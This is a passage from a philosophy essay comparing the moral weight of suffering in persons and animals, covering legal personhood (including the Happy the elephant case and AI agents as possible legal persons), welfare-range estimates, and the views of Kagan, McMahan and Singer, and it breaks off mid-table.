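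### Personhood as a bundle

All these philosophers look for something about a being that makes it a person. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) think there is no such thing to discover. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers, often to solve a practical problem, and they think the society can grant some of these without the others. They compare it to property rights, which can also be split, as when a tenant may farm a field that only the landlord can sell.

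The law can treat something as a person, or much like one, without assuming that it is conscious. Under maritime law, when a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, recognizing it as an ancestor of the local Māori people.

Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. A society could make the agent itself answerable and let a court seize its funds, without giving it a vote or deciding whether it has experiences.

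This is a sensible way to think about liability, but it has a serious problem as an account of moral personhood. If persons are whoever a society counts as persons, a society that denied personhood to its slaves made no mistake about them. Leibo and colleagues treat the claim that someone is a person as an emphatic political demand, so they could join the abolitionists in making it. But the abolitionists thought that facts about the slaves justified the demand, and those facts would have been just as true if nobody had accepted them.

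### The elephant Happy

Moral personhood is distinct from *legal personhood*, which is the standing to hold rights or duties under the law. Corporations have it for many purposes. In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation, asked the New York courts to grant legal personhood to Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for about four decades.

The organisation petitioned for a writ of habeas corpus, an old procedure for challenging unlawful imprisonment. It argued that Happy was an autonomous and cognitively complex being with a right to bodily liberty, and asked the court to move her to an elephant sanctuary. It did not accuse the zoo of cruelty or of breaking any animal welfare law. Several experts submitted statements about elephants' self-awareness, long-term memory and empathy.

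New York's highest court rejected the petition in June 2022, by five to two. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) wrote for the majority that elephants' intelligence and capacity for self-awareness were essentially undisputed, but that such capacities do not decide who can use the writ. The writ, she wrote, protects humans "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by law". She added that legal personhood often goes with the capacity to take on legal duties. Corporations have such duties, but animals can bear them neither "individually nor collectively".

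The majority also worried that if a ruling for Happy let elephants use the writ, courts would have to decide whether dolphins, dogs and pigs could use it too, and that the consequences could reach farming, medical research and pet ownership. It thought such a change was a matter for the legislature.

Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, replied that the majority had confused who can confer rights with who can hold them. Humans give rights to children and to profoundly disabled adults who may never be able to bear duties, and they protect bald eagles from capture, which he counted as a right too. He argued that it doesn't help to point out that the children are human, because social contract theory does not allow some members of a species to bind the others without their consent. He noted that courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law regarded as property. Wilson wanted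 a court to weigh Happy's interest in liberty against the zoo's interest in keeping her.

In her dissent, Judge Jenny Rivera called the majority's reasoning circular. She said it gave humans the right to habeas corpus because they are human and denied it to elephants because they are not, when the case was about whether that difference should matter. Rivera thought that any autonomous being could use the writ, and she would have ordered Happy's release to a sanctuary. Neither she nor Wilson treated elephants as equal to humans.

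The dissents make the stronger argument about duties, since a test that each individual had to pass would exclude every infant. The majority's worry about drawing a line is harder to dismiss because, as DiFiore noted, Rivera left "autonomy" undefined, and it could apply to a great many species. But the judges hardly disagreed about Happy's mind, which is the part of the case that would matter most to Locke or Tooley. Neither outcome in court could have shown whether she was a person in their sense, because the law can grant personhood to things without minds, as New Zealand's did to a river.

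Later petitions have failed too. The most recent failure was in October 2026, when Judge Kunselman wrote for a Pennsylvania appeals court that "Chattels", meaning movable property, "have no right to the Great Writ" (*Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, 2026).

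## How much different minds can suffer and flourish

The figures of 15 units for the woman's broken leg and 10 for the dog's were only suppositions. Nobody can measure real figures for suffering, or work them out from the fact that a being is a person. To compare the suffering of two different minds, we have to reason from what each mind can do.

### What a person has to lose

McMahan's three reasons why a broken leg may be worse for the woman than for the dog apply to physical suffering in general. The first is the suffering's *opportunity cost*, meaning the good things it prevents while it lasts. A migraine might keep a woman from a day's work and an evening with friends, but keep a dog only from a walk and perhaps its dinner.

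Suffering can also make the rest of a life worse. McMahan's example is sexual abuse in childhood, which can turn what would have been a long and unusually happy life into a miserable one. Early suffering can harm an animal's later life too, but most animals live for less time than people, and McMahan thinks their lives cannot go as well, so they have less future well-being to lose.

The third is understanding. Someone with a pain in her side may know it is a pulled muscle and ignore it, or know it is a tumour and lie awake.

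McMahan calls all three differences *extrinsic* because they don't concern the suffering itself. That description fits the first two better than the third, since the woman who lies awake suffers more as well as losing more. The third difference may mostly disappear when pain is very severe. When McMahan had kidney stones, the pain filled his consciousness and suppressed all thought for much of the time. He thinks a dog or a chimpanzee could have an almost identical experience, though he would still lose more to the pain than the dog would.

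People sometimes add that animals suffer less because they live in the present. McMahan (2015), in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, accepts that an animal's weak connection to its own future makes death a smaller misfortune for it, but he thinks this doesn't make its present pain less bad.

### Pain without understanding

In 2011 the philosopher Sahar Akhtar argued that living in the present could make pain worse. *Animals Suffer Too* (Rakover 2019), a reply to her paper, quotes her two reasons. People can soften a pain by remembering better times, expecting it to end or thinking about something else. They can also accept pain for the sake of something they want later, which Akhtar considered the more important reason. Only the first reason is about how much the pain hurts. A marathon runner's blisters may hurt as much as a dog's sore paws, but she has decided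 that finishing the race is worth the pain.

Rollin (2011), in *Animal Pain*, claims that an animal in pain cannot even hope for the pain to stop: "their entire universe is the pain". He was thinking partly of pets being treated for cancer. A person may put up with months of nausea from chemotherapy so that she can see her children graduate, whereas a dog feels the nausea but cannot want the extra years of life.

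Singer made a similar point about capturing wild animals in *Animal Liberation*. Soldiers can tell a prisoner of war that they will search him and lock him up but won't otherwise harm him, and that he will go home when the war is over. Nobody can explain this to a wild animal. It cannot tell an attempt to catch it from an attempt to kill it, so both terrify it equally.

Research on humans gives some support to both sides. Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species*, a report on how strongly different animals feel pleasure and pain, cites a study in which people who were better at ignoring distractions were less sensitive to pain. But it also cites evidence that people rate pain as more severe when they think it is unfair, and that anxious anticipation can make pain feel worse.

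The claim that animals have no hope is too strong, as one of Rollin's own stories suggests. A friend of his drew blood from dogs every day for a vaccine study, playing with each dog first and giving it a treat afterwards. One day a dog howled as she was leaving, and she realised she had forgotten to draw its blood. The dog had evidently been expecting the game and the treat.

Animals can also fear pain before it comes. Rakover gave rats an electric shock in one box while a light was on. He then moved them to a second box, where a weak shock gradually became stronger, and let them escape to the first box, where the light was on again. The rats typically put up with the new shock until it was about 23% as strong as the original, so they accepted some pain to stay away from a place that frightened them.

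Akhtar speculated that the worst-off creatures may be those with only a basic sense of time, who can dread pain but can't look forward to its end. Rethink Priorities thinks many birds and mammals may be like this.

### A medical procedure on an adult and a dog

Suppose a woman and a dog each have an infected wound that someone has to clean every morning for a week. The cleaning takes ten minutes, and the physical pain is the same for both.

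The woman knows why the nurse is hurting her and when it will be over, and she can ask for a pause. Strangers hold the dog down, helped by the owner it trusts. By the fourth morning it trembles at the smell of the clinic, and nobody can tell it that only a few sessions are left. Ten minutes of pain keeps neither of them from doing much else, so the dog probably has the worse time.

Now suppose the woman is a violinist, the wound is on her left hand, and the surgeon has warned her she may lose a finger. She thinks about this during every session and for most of the night. If she loses it, she also loses decades of playing. The dog has the same infection in its paw and knows nothing about the danger. This time the woman probably suffers more, and she certainly has more to lose.

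She is equally intelligent in both versions, but what she knows reassures her in the first and frightens her in the second. Neither a rule that smarter beings suffer more nor a rule that they suffer less fits both versions. Some of the dog's fear is also avoidable. Rollin describes research in which animals reacted much less to a shock when a bell had warned them of it, and he notes that laboratory animals mind a procedure less if a reward follows.

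### How good a life can be

Even if a dog can suffer as badly as a person, a person's life may be able to go much better than a dog's. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He thought that people who know both mental and bodily pleasures prefer the mental ones, and would not give them up for any amount of bodily pleasure. He concluded that it is "better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied," because only the human knows both kinds of pleasure.

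The human doesn't know both sides, though, since no human has enjoyed a mud bath as a pig does. McMahan accepts that some higher pleasures may take priority over any amount of certain lower ones, but he denies that the lower ones are worthless. If they were, a small child's enjoyment of her bath would matter only if it helped her have better pleasures later.

How much better a person's life can go than a dog's depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers usually divide theories of welfare into three groups.

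*Hedonism* is the view that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. If only the intensity and length of a pleasure count, a woman absorbed in a great novel is no better off than a dog rolling in the grass, provided the dog enjoys itself as much. How intensely the dog can feel pleasure limits how well its life can go at any moment. Mill was also a hedonist, but he counted the quality of pleasures too, so he could set this limit much higher for humans.

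On *desire theories*, a being is well off to the extent that it gets what it wants. A person can want to finish a book or see her grandchildren grow up, so she has more desires to satisfy than a dog does. If welfare is the total amount of satisfied desire, her life can therefore go much better than the dog's. But if welfare is the share of a being's desires that are satisfied, a dog that wants only food, walks and company, and gets them all, is doing as well as anyone could.

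According to *objective list theories*, certain things are good for a being in themselves, such as knowledge, love, freedom and virtue. These theories usually imply that persons can flourish more than other beings, because persons are capable of more of these goods. A dog, for example, can love someone but can't understand geometry.

One theory of welfare can apply to every animal, even if some animals cannot obtain all of the goods it includes. Although flying is good for birds but not for fish, they do not need separate theories. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* argues that flying is good for birds because of what it lets them do, such as finding food and escaping from predators.

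None of this shows that persons can also be *worse* off than dogs. Being able to enjoy music may give a person better days than a dog has, but lacking that ability wouldn't make a dog's kidney stones hurt less.

### Estimating welfare ranges

In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities published estimates of the *welfare range* of 11 farmed species, as a fraction of the human range. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states an animal can be in at a given time. Rethink Priorities assumed that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain (hedonism), so the range depends on how intense an animal's pleasures and pains can be.

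Nobody can observe that intensity directly, so the researchers began with theories about why animals evolved to feel pleasure and pain. Pain may tell an animal that something is bad for it, help it learn to avoid the thing, and let it weigh one need against another, such as hunger against the danger of being eaten. These functions limit what is plausible. A pain too faint to notice wouldn't make an animal rest an injured leg, and constant agony would leave it unable to do anything useful. (Perhaps an insect could manage with faint feelings as long as some were stronger than others, but the earlier Rethink Priorities report finds it hard to see how a feeling could be both faint and highly motivating.)

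The researchers then looked for traits that might go with more intense feelings. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* records what they found in the scientific literature on more than 90 traits. One is reversal learning, the ability to switch to a different behavior when the old one stops bringing a reward. They judged whether each species probably had each trait, and marked the trait as unknown if they found no relevant research.

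Finally, they built several models that turned this evidence into welfare ranges, and combined the results. They adjusted the figures for the possibility that some animals experience time faster than humans do, and for the probability that each species is sentient at all. These are the results for six of the species, with the human range as 1:

| Species | Middle (median) | Low to high (5th to 95th percentile) |
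|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

The estimates are so uncertain that a shrimp's welfare range could be zero or larger than a human's. Rethink Priorities calls the numbers placeholders, but it is more confident about some broader claims. For example, if hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, it thinks there is a 65% chance that the welfare ranges of humans and the farmed vertebrates are within a factor of ten of each other.

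The figure for chickens concerns the extremes a chicken can feel at a given moment and leaves out how long it lives, so it doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person. A welfare range also doesn't show how bad a particular injury is. Suppose that humans range from −50 to 50 and dogs, which were not among the 11 species, from −25 to 25. A broken leg might put a calm, well-informed woman at −15 and a terrified dog at −20.

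To compare real harms, one also has to estimate where an animal is within its welfare range. Rethink Priorities gives an example in which hens have a tenth of the human range, from −5 to 5. Hens in ordinary cages are halfway to their worst possible state, at −2.5, and hens in cage-free barns are a quarter of the way there, at −1.25. Moving a hen from a cage to a barn for a year therefore gains 1.25 units. A healthy human year is worth 50 units, so moving 40 hens does as much good as adding one such year to someone's life. This assumes that a unit of welfare counts equally in a hen and a human, and that a hen's worst state is as bad as its best state is good. If hens ranged from −9 to 1 instead, their range would be just as wide, but the same move would gain 2.25 units.

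### Criticisms of the estimates

Brobin (2026) argues in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* that a species may score badly because nobody has studied it. The researchers also treated traits as either present or absent, so a shrimp and a bonobo both count as social even though a bonobo's social life is probably far more complex. They had to decide which traits to include and how much weight to give each model, and different choices could have produced very different numbers. According to *Two critiques of Rethink Priorities’ Moral Weights project*, the behavioural and mental traits got 60% of the weight and a model based on the nervous system got 30%.

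The missing data may be the most serious problem, because many of the traits scientists know least about are emotional ones, which probably matter most for how bad an animal can feel. Rethink Priorities finds it implausible that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon, but kept the result because it had no principled way to correct it.

Some critics would rather count neurons, on the theory that a bigger brain feels more. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a honeybee's about a million, so a range strictly proportional to neurons would make the bee's figure thousands of times smaller than 0.071. Even as one model among several, neuron counts reduce the low estimate for pigs from 0.20 to 0.005.

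But many neurons may have nothing to do with feeling. As Brobin notes, some may only help with tasks such as mathematics, and neurons also differ in size, firing rate and number of connections. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Few people would conclude that elephants can suffer three times as much as humans. Scientists could count only the neurons involved in feeling, but they would first have to identify them.

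Bob Fischer, who wrote the report on the estimates, replied to Brobin that he agreed with all of these limitations and had never taken the precise numbers very seriously. He pointed out that more research on fish would probably raise their figures, while measuring traits by degree would lower some animals' figures. The project's general approach was to assume that species are similar unless there is evidence of a difference. That is reasonable if human abilities mostly add variety to experience rather than intensity, as Fischer suspects, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that humans feel much more.

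The estimates also depend on hedonism. Rethink Priorities thinks that rejecting it would reduce the animals' figures by about two-thirds at most, because pleasure and pain matter on nearly every theory of welfare. That would still leave pigs at about 0.17. Someone who agrees with Mill that no amount of lower pleasure can equal the higher kind would not accept this limit, since on that view a pig's pleasures can't be measured on the same scale as a person's higher pleasures.

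### Finding out that a being is a person

Suppose researchers discover that dolphins have a conscious sense of their own past and future. On some definitions this would make dolphins persons, or close to it. It could also raise estimates of how much some things harm them and lower estimates for others. A captive dolphin that remembers the open sea and expects to spend the rest of its life in a tank may be much worse off than one that notices only the tank. But a dolphin that can look ahead might bear a painful treatment more easily if it has learned that the pain always stops.

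Some persons might not be able to suffer at all. Mogensen's Artemis, who acts on her own considered judgments but feels neither joy nor sorrow, could be a person on some accounts, but on a hedonist view her welfare range is zero. Existing AI systems are also hard to assess. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini place language agents very close to adult humans in the complexity of their behaviour, and much closer than self-driving cars. On a desire theory, this complexity may be evidence that a lot can go well or badly for them. It is much weaker evidence about how intensely they feel anything. Rethink Priorities' method would not help much with that question, because it starts from the function of pain in evolved animals.

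In all these cases, the estimate depends on what the being can feel, want or understand. If a philosopher adopts a broader definition of "person" that includes elephants, she has learned nothing about how much it hurts an elephant to step on a thorn.

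## Does the same suffering count for more in a person?

Suppose again that the woman's broken leg and the dog's are equally bad for them, at 10 units each, counting all the effects of the pain. If her 10 units should still count for more, the reason must be something about who she is.

Unitarians deny that the same suffering counts for more in a person than in a dog. Kagan thinks it does, because a person has a higher moral status. McMahan is inclined to agree, but doubts that the difference can be large.

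### Pain is pain

Kagan uses *unitarianism* for the view that people and animals share a single moral status, so that equal amounts of suffering count equally whoever suffers. He avoided "egalitarianism" because it already refers to the view that equality of welfare is valuable in itself, which a unitarian need not believe.

Singer summed up the unitarian view as "pain is pain". In his 1996 book *Taking Animals Seriously*, DeGrazia asked how "one's intelligence, sensitivity, and the like" could be relevant to how much a given amount of pain matters. Intelligence can make a pain worse, for example by letting someone dread another day of it, but the 10 units already include that dread. Apart from such effects, the woman's ability to do algebra seems irrelevant to how much her pain matters.

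Jaquet, in *What’s Wrong with Speciesism*, sets out Singer's argument for equal weight in three steps:

1. We should give equal consideration to like interests.
2. If so, we should give equal consideration to the equal interests of humans and other animals.
3. Therefore, we should give equal consideration to the equal interests of humans and other animals.

Kagan objected that "like" can mean two things and that the argument fails either way. On the first meaning, two interests are alike if they matter equally to the welfare of the beings that have them. Kagan's example is two equally miserable prisoners, one innocent and the other guilty of a horrible crime. Many people think the innocent prisoner's suffering should count for more, so they have to reject the first step. On the second meaning, two interests are alike if they are the same in every morally relevant way. Hardly anyone would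 deny that such interests deserve equal consideration, but then the second step assumes that species is not morally relevant, which is what Singer was trying to prove.

Singer replied in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016) that he meant the first sense. He argued that someone who counts equal interests equally can still support punishment, because it deters crimes that would hurt other people. As Jaquet points out, this explains why we should punish the guilty prisoner but not why his suffering would matter less. A unitarian could deny that it matters less, or could claim only that equal suffering counts equally when nobody deserves it and all other considerations are equal, which is how McMahan reads Singer and DeGrazia. The example of the two prisoners is not an objection to this more modest claim.

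Singer also has an argument for the first step. People believe that all humans are equal, yet humans differ in strength, intelligence and every other ability. So human equality must be a moral rule, and Singer thinks the rule is to give equal weight to equal interests. Jaquet replies that a rule covering only human interests would explain human equality just as well, and he is right that Singer's broader rule doesn't follow. But the argument still counts against ranking suffering by intelligence, since few people think a toothache matters more in a more intelligent person.

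Jaquet prefers to argue that species membership is a merely biological property, like skin colour, and that such properties don't affect how much someone's interests count. This may well show that a pain doesn't matter more just because a human has it. But Jaquet contrasts biological properties with psychological ones such as rationality and self-consciousness, and those are what make the woman a person. Someone can accept his argument and still think that her pain counts for more than the dog's.

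### Capacities that come in degrees

On a *hierarchical view*, some beings count for more than others. *Moral Vegetarianism* (DeGrazia 2009) describes two versions. A two-tier theory gives some weight to animals' interests but more to the comparable interests of persons, or of humans. A sliding-scale theory weights each creature's interests according to how developed its mental capacities are.

Kagan's argument for hierarchy has two premises:

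1. The features that make a being matter come in degrees, so that some beings have more of them than others.
2. Unless something prevents it, beings that have more of these features count for more.

People have more of these features than animals do, so people count for more. By the same reasoning, some animals count for more than others.

Ouyang (2024) explains in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* that the features Kagan has in mind are the capacity for pleasure and pain, and agency, which requires preferences about how one's life should go. Kagan also gives some weight to capacities that a being may develop later or could have had.

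A unitarian will probably reject the second premise. In many countries voters must be 18, but a 60-year-old's vote doesn't count for more than a 20-year-old's. Sentience might work the same way. A being that can feel more may have more at stake, which a unitarian already counts, but it doesn't follow that each unit of its suffering should count for more.

Kagan accepts that status doesn't always rise with capacity. He thinks moral rules have to suit people as they are, with limited knowledge and limited motivation, and nobody could keep track of hundreds of levels of status. He expects about half a dozen at most, and offers a rough list to illustrate the idea:

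- persons
- the most intelligent animals, such as dolphins, whales, squid and great apes
- dogs, pigs and parrots
- rabbits, cows and squirrels
- other birds, fish and reptiles
- insects and spiders

With so few levels, he can also put all ordinary adults on the same one. He admits that the same reasoning could in principle leave only one level, which would be unitarianism, but he thinks people can draw more distinctions than that.

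Kagan works out how much a being's suffering counts by multiplying it by the being's status. Persons have a status multiplier of 1, and other animals have a fraction of that. If a dog's multiplier is a half, suffering that is −10 for the dog makes the outcome worse by only 5, while the same suffering in a person makes it worse by 10.

Kagan supports this with an example about toothache. If a person and a mouse have equally painful toothaches, he thinks it is more important to stop the person's. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, agrees that we should help the person, but for a different reason. People with toothache find it hard to work, learn or enjoy their friends' company, so the person has more to lose.

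Lloyd proposes a fairer test. A woman who is out walking and doing nothing in particular stubs her toe, and so does a dog. The two pains are equal, neither expected it, and both forget it at once. Lloyd thinks the two pains matter equally, and he would rather prevent the dog's if it were slightly worse. He suspects that people who still favour the woman do so because they find it easier to imagine being a human than a dog.

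He concedes that his example doesn't rule out every hierarchical view, because status might make a difference only to serious harms. He gives a formula in which, roughly, the badness of a harm is a number slightly above 1 raised to an exponent, and the exponent is the victim's status multiplied by the amount of pain. If the number is 1.01 and the dog has a status of 1 and the woman a status of 2, one unit of pain scores almost the same for both, 1.01 for the dog and 1.02 for the woman, but 100 units score about 2.7 and 7.3.

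However, the formula is flawed because it gives a score of 1 to no pain at all. If we subtract that 1 from each score, the small pain scores 0.01 for the dog and 0.02 for the woman, so hers still counts twice as much. A defender of hierarchy who wants status to matter only for serious harms needs a different formula and an explanation of why it should work that way.

### Expensive cheese for mice

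Kagan's main argument against unitarianism concerns how welfare is distributed. Many people care about the distribution as well as the total. If men were extremely well off and women were badly off, that would be troubling even if the total were high. Philosophers have proposed several principles to explain why. *Egalitarians* object to the inequality itself. *Prioritarians* think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. *Sufficientarians* want to bring everyone up to a decent minimum. Others think people should have the welfare they deserve.

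Kagan argues that none of these principles fits with unitarianism. Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, lay out his argument in seven steps:

1. Many animals, such as mice, have much lower welfare than humans even when their lives go fairly well.
2. If unitarianism and any of the four principles are true, this gap is a serious moral concern.
3. If it is a serious moral concern, we have to put a lot of resources into improving the lives of small animals.
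4. That is deeply implausible.
5. So either unitarianism is false or all four principles are.
6. The principles are not false.
7. So unitarianism is false.

Kagan imagines us leaving out expensive cheeses for mice, seeds for birds and carrots for rabbits. He thinks animals have a claim to a fair share, but a weaker one than people have, because their status is lower. A sufficientarian, for example, could set a much lower minimum for a mouse than for a person, so that a reasonably contented mouse already has enough.

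Brouwer and van der Deijl reject the third step. They compare spending $10 on a malaria net for a person with spending it on cheese for a mouse. The mouse is worse off, so a prioritarian gives its gains extra weight, but the person may gain far more. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 unit to the mouse and the net is worth 20 to the person. If the mouse's gains count ten times as much, the net is still the better choice, by 20 to 10. If they count 30 times as much, the cheese is better, so their reply depends on how strong the priority is. They admit that it may not work against sufficientarians.

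Brouwer and van der Deijl also doubt that people can do much for mice. Giving them cheese might disturb their natural habitat, people cannot make them live much longer, and mice cannot tell anyone what they would like. Brouwer and van der Deijl think it would do far more good to stop eating animals, and they don't consider that too much to ask. They are also surprised that Kagan complains that a theory is too demanding, since his first book, *The Limits of Morality*, defended consequentialism against that complaint.

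This is a good answer to the claim that unitarians would have to spend their money on mice. But Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, points out that Kagan sometimes makes a different claim, that there is nothing morally troubling about mice being worse off than people. If we could give one unit of welfare either to a contented mouse or to a fairly happy person, a unitarian who is also a prioritarian would have to prefer the mouse, regardless of what it costs to help mice. Crummett agrees that this seems absurd.

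He argues that Kagan has the same problem. In fantasy stories, elves have minds much like ours but live for many centuries. Readers don't conclude that society should heavily favour humans to make up for their short lives. Kagan can't explain this by saying that humans have a lower status than elves, because their mental capacities are about the same.

Crummett also gives a real example, comparing Greenland sharks, which live for an estimated 300 to 500 years, with mice, which live for a year or two. Nobody really knows whether the two have similar mental capacities, but if they do, they have the same status on Kagan's view. Yet few people think a zookeeper has a strong reason to improve the mice's enclosure instead of the sharks' to make up for the mice's shorter lives.

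Crummett explains this by saying that people care less about inequality caused by nature than about inequality caused by injustice. If they are right to care less, unitarians can say that the gap between mice and people is also natural, so it doesn't need a remedy. If they are wrong, people's intuitions about natural inequality are unreliable, including the one about mice that Kagan's argument relies on.

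Sufficientarianism might help Kagan, since perhaps elves, humans, sharks and mice all have enough for beings of their status. Crummett replies that our sense of what is enough depends on how long a species normally lives. If we were elves, we would think that someone who died at 80 had been cheated of a decent life. On Kagan's view, though, what counts as enough is supposed to depend on mental capacities, which elves and humans share.

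Other critics think the intuition about mice is biased. *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less* (Elmore, 2022) discusses an objection from the philosopher Jeff Sebo, who thinks people underestimate both what animals are capable of and how much they matter. He thinks they do this partly out of prejudice in favour of their own species and partly because taking animals seriously would force them to change how they live. Sebo therefore puts little trust in intuitions about simple cases and would rely more on general principles.

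Ouyang compares humans to the emperors of ancient China, who would have thought it absurd to give most of their wealth to ordinary people. Powerful people tend to confuse what is right with what suits them. Animals have a harder time correcting this bias than the emperors' subjects did, because animals cannot petition or revolt.

Elmore argues in Kagan's defense that a bias being common doesn't show that Kagan has failed to overcome it, and that people who work in animal ethics may have acquired biases of their own. This is fair, and Ouyang doesn't claim to have shown that we owe mice large transfers. The charge of bias weakens Kagan's argument but doesn't refute it. Crummett's objection is stronger, because it applies even if we trust the intuition about mice.

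### What lower status doesn't excuse

Kagan worries that readers will think he is defending how people treat animals now. He calls that treatment "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions" and says that nothing in his view justifies it. He thinks animals count for less than people but for far more than people usually acknowledge.

A multiplier below 1 reduces the weight of an animal's suffering without removing it. If a hen's status is a tenth of a person's, and a year in a cage is 50 units bad for her, her suffering still counts as 5 units. To justify the cage, cheaper eggs would have to be worth more than 5 units to the people who eat them, even before we consider any rights the hen may have.

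With a multiplier of one in a thousand, however, her year would count as only 0.05 units, and the cage would be much easier to defend. Kagan's argument from degrees doesn't establish which figure is right. He acknowledges that he lacks the detailed hierarchical theory that a careful case against present practices would need. He still thinks hierarchy is the better basis for reform, because he expects that many efforts to help animals will fail until more philosophers recognise that animals count for less than people.

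### Two reasons to stop the same pain

McMahan reaches his view by considering his imagined animal, which has no memory, desires or expectations. He calls such beings *unconnected individuals*. An unconnected individual is little more than the place where suffering happens. We have a reason to stop the suffering because it is bad, but hardly any further reason that concerns the sufferer.

McMahan thinks there are two reasons to stop a person's suffering. One is again that the suffering is bad, and the other is that it is happening to someone who matters in herself. Even if the suffering is equal and has no further effects, he finds it hard to believe that the reason not to hurt a person is only as strong as the reason not to hurt an unconnected individual.

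McMahan considers several ways of combining the two reasons. In the simplest, a person's status adds a fixed amount. If it adds 50 units, a person's pain of 90 would count as 140 and take priority over a pain of 100 in an unconnected individual. But a pinprick that is 1 unit bad for a person would count as 51, so preventing it would be more important than relieving 50 units of agony in an unconnected individual. McMahan concludes that the reason given by status has to be stronger when the suffering is worse.

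Another way is to multiply the badness of the suffering by a number that reflects the individual's moral status. In McMahan's example, an unconnected individual's suffering is −100 and a person's is −90. The unconnected individual has no moral status in McMahan's sense, so its multiplier is 1 and its suffering still counts as −100. If the person's multiplier is 2, her suffering counts as −180, so stopping it takes priority even though it is less bad.

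McMahan suspects that adding is better than multiplying, provided that the added amount varies with the suffering. But the two methods may give the same answer. If the reason given by status is always as strong as the reason given by the badness of the suffering, then adding 90 to 90 makes 180, the same as doubling 90. The methods give different answers only if the added reason grows faster or more slowly than the suffering.

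McMahan thinks his proposal has one advantage over Kagan's, which is that nobody's suffering ever counts for less than its full badness. On Kagan's scale, half of a dog's 10 units of suffering seem not to count. But Kagan could avoid this by giving unconnected individuals a multiplier of 1 and persons a multiplier of 2, with most animals in between. Doubling every multiplier doesn't change who gets help first, because that depends on the ratio between them.

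Most animals that people deal with are not unconnected individuals. Adult mammals have memories, beliefs and desires, and McMahan thinks they matter in themselves, though less than persons do. To test whether their pain also counts for less, he returns to the example of his kidney stones and imagines an animal next to him in the same agony. A stranger who can help only one of them tosses a coin and helps the animal.

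The stranger saw that McMahan and the other individual were in equal agony and gave each an equal chance of being helped. McMahan thinks the stranger should have helped him. He could complain that persons ought to be partial to one another, or that the pain was doing him more harm. But he doubts he could honestly complain that he had the higher moral status.

This example made him consider a compromise in which suffering might count for less only in beings whose minds have no, or almost no, connections over time, and count equally in everyone else. A dog's agony would then matter as much as his own.

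He rejects the compromise because he thinks killing is more seriously wrong when the victim has a higher status. Suffering is bad in itself, whereas death is bad mainly because it prevents further good life. He argues that it would be strange if someone's status gave others a reason not to deprive her of future goods but no reason not to make her suffer. So he leans towards the view that an animal's suffering counts for less than a person's, but finds it hard to believe "that it could matter much less".

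McMahan's argument from killing is not very strong, and he gives a reason to doubt it himself. Most people think that murdering a 50-year-old is as wrong as murdering a 30-year-old, although the younger victim loses far more. But they think that hurting someone for ten seconds is much less serious than hurting them just as badly for twenty hours. If the wrongness of killing doesn't depend on the size of the harm but the wrongness of causing pain does, status might affect one and not the other.

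The example of the unconnected individual may also be less reliable than it looks. It is hard to imagine a pain that involves no fear and no wish for it to stop, yet is as bad as a person's. Someone who thinks such a pain matters less may be picturing a milder one.

### Counting the same abilities twice

If a person's mental capacities make an injury worse for her, it seems unfair to use the same capacities to give her suffering extra weight. Brouwer and van der Deijl raise this objection against Kagan. Suppose a broken leg is 10 units bad for a dog and 20 for a woman, because she can remember and plan. If the same abilities also give her twice the dog's moral status, her broken leg counts four times as much as the dog's.

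In other cases a person's abilities don't affect how bad the harm is. Brouwer and van der Deijl imagine a villain who forces us to divide a fixed amount of pain between a human and an animal, both of whom will forget it straight away. They ask why it should matter here that the human can appreciate fine art.

The best reply to the first part of the objection is that one fact can matter twice if it matters for two different reasons. When a man betrays a close friend, the friend's trust makes the betrayal hurt more and also makes it a worse thing to do. Nobody would call this double counting. Kagan could likewise say that a woman's capacities affect both how bad an injury is for her and how much she matters. McMahan's distinction between the badness of suffering and the status of the sufferer allows for both effects.

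Someone who holds a hierarchical view could also base status on capacities other than those that make suffering worse. On Ouyang's account, Kagan thinks agency matters because an agent has a will that deserves respect. Respect for a woman's will is a good reason not to overrule her decisions, but it is less clear why that respect should make her headache count for more than a dog's equally bad headache, when both want the pain to stop.

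So the reply addresses the charge of double counting but not the part of the objection about the villain. To answer that part, Kagan needs to explain why a capacity that doesn't change a pain should change how much the pain counts. DeGrazia raises the same question, and Kagan's argument from degrees assumes an answer without giving one.

A multiplier also adds no moral weight for an agent without welfare, such as Mogensen's Artemis, since zero welfare multiplied by any status is still zero. If her agency makes her matter, it must do so in some other way.

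### When a dolphin turns out to be a person

The three views differ on what should happen when people learn that a being is a person. Suppose a captive dolphin has 10 units of suffering, a woman has 8, and a vet who is also a doctor can help only one of them. Researchers then discover that dolphins have all the mental capacities of persons, but their estimate of this dolphin's suffering stays the same.

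We have to make up some multipliers to compare the views. For Kagan, let the dolphin's status rise from 0.5 to 1, the same as the woman's. For McMahan, let it rise from 1.8 to 2, because he thinks an animal's suffering cannot matter much less than a person's.

| View | Dolphin before the discovery | Dolphin after the discovery | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitarianism | 10 | 10 | 8 |
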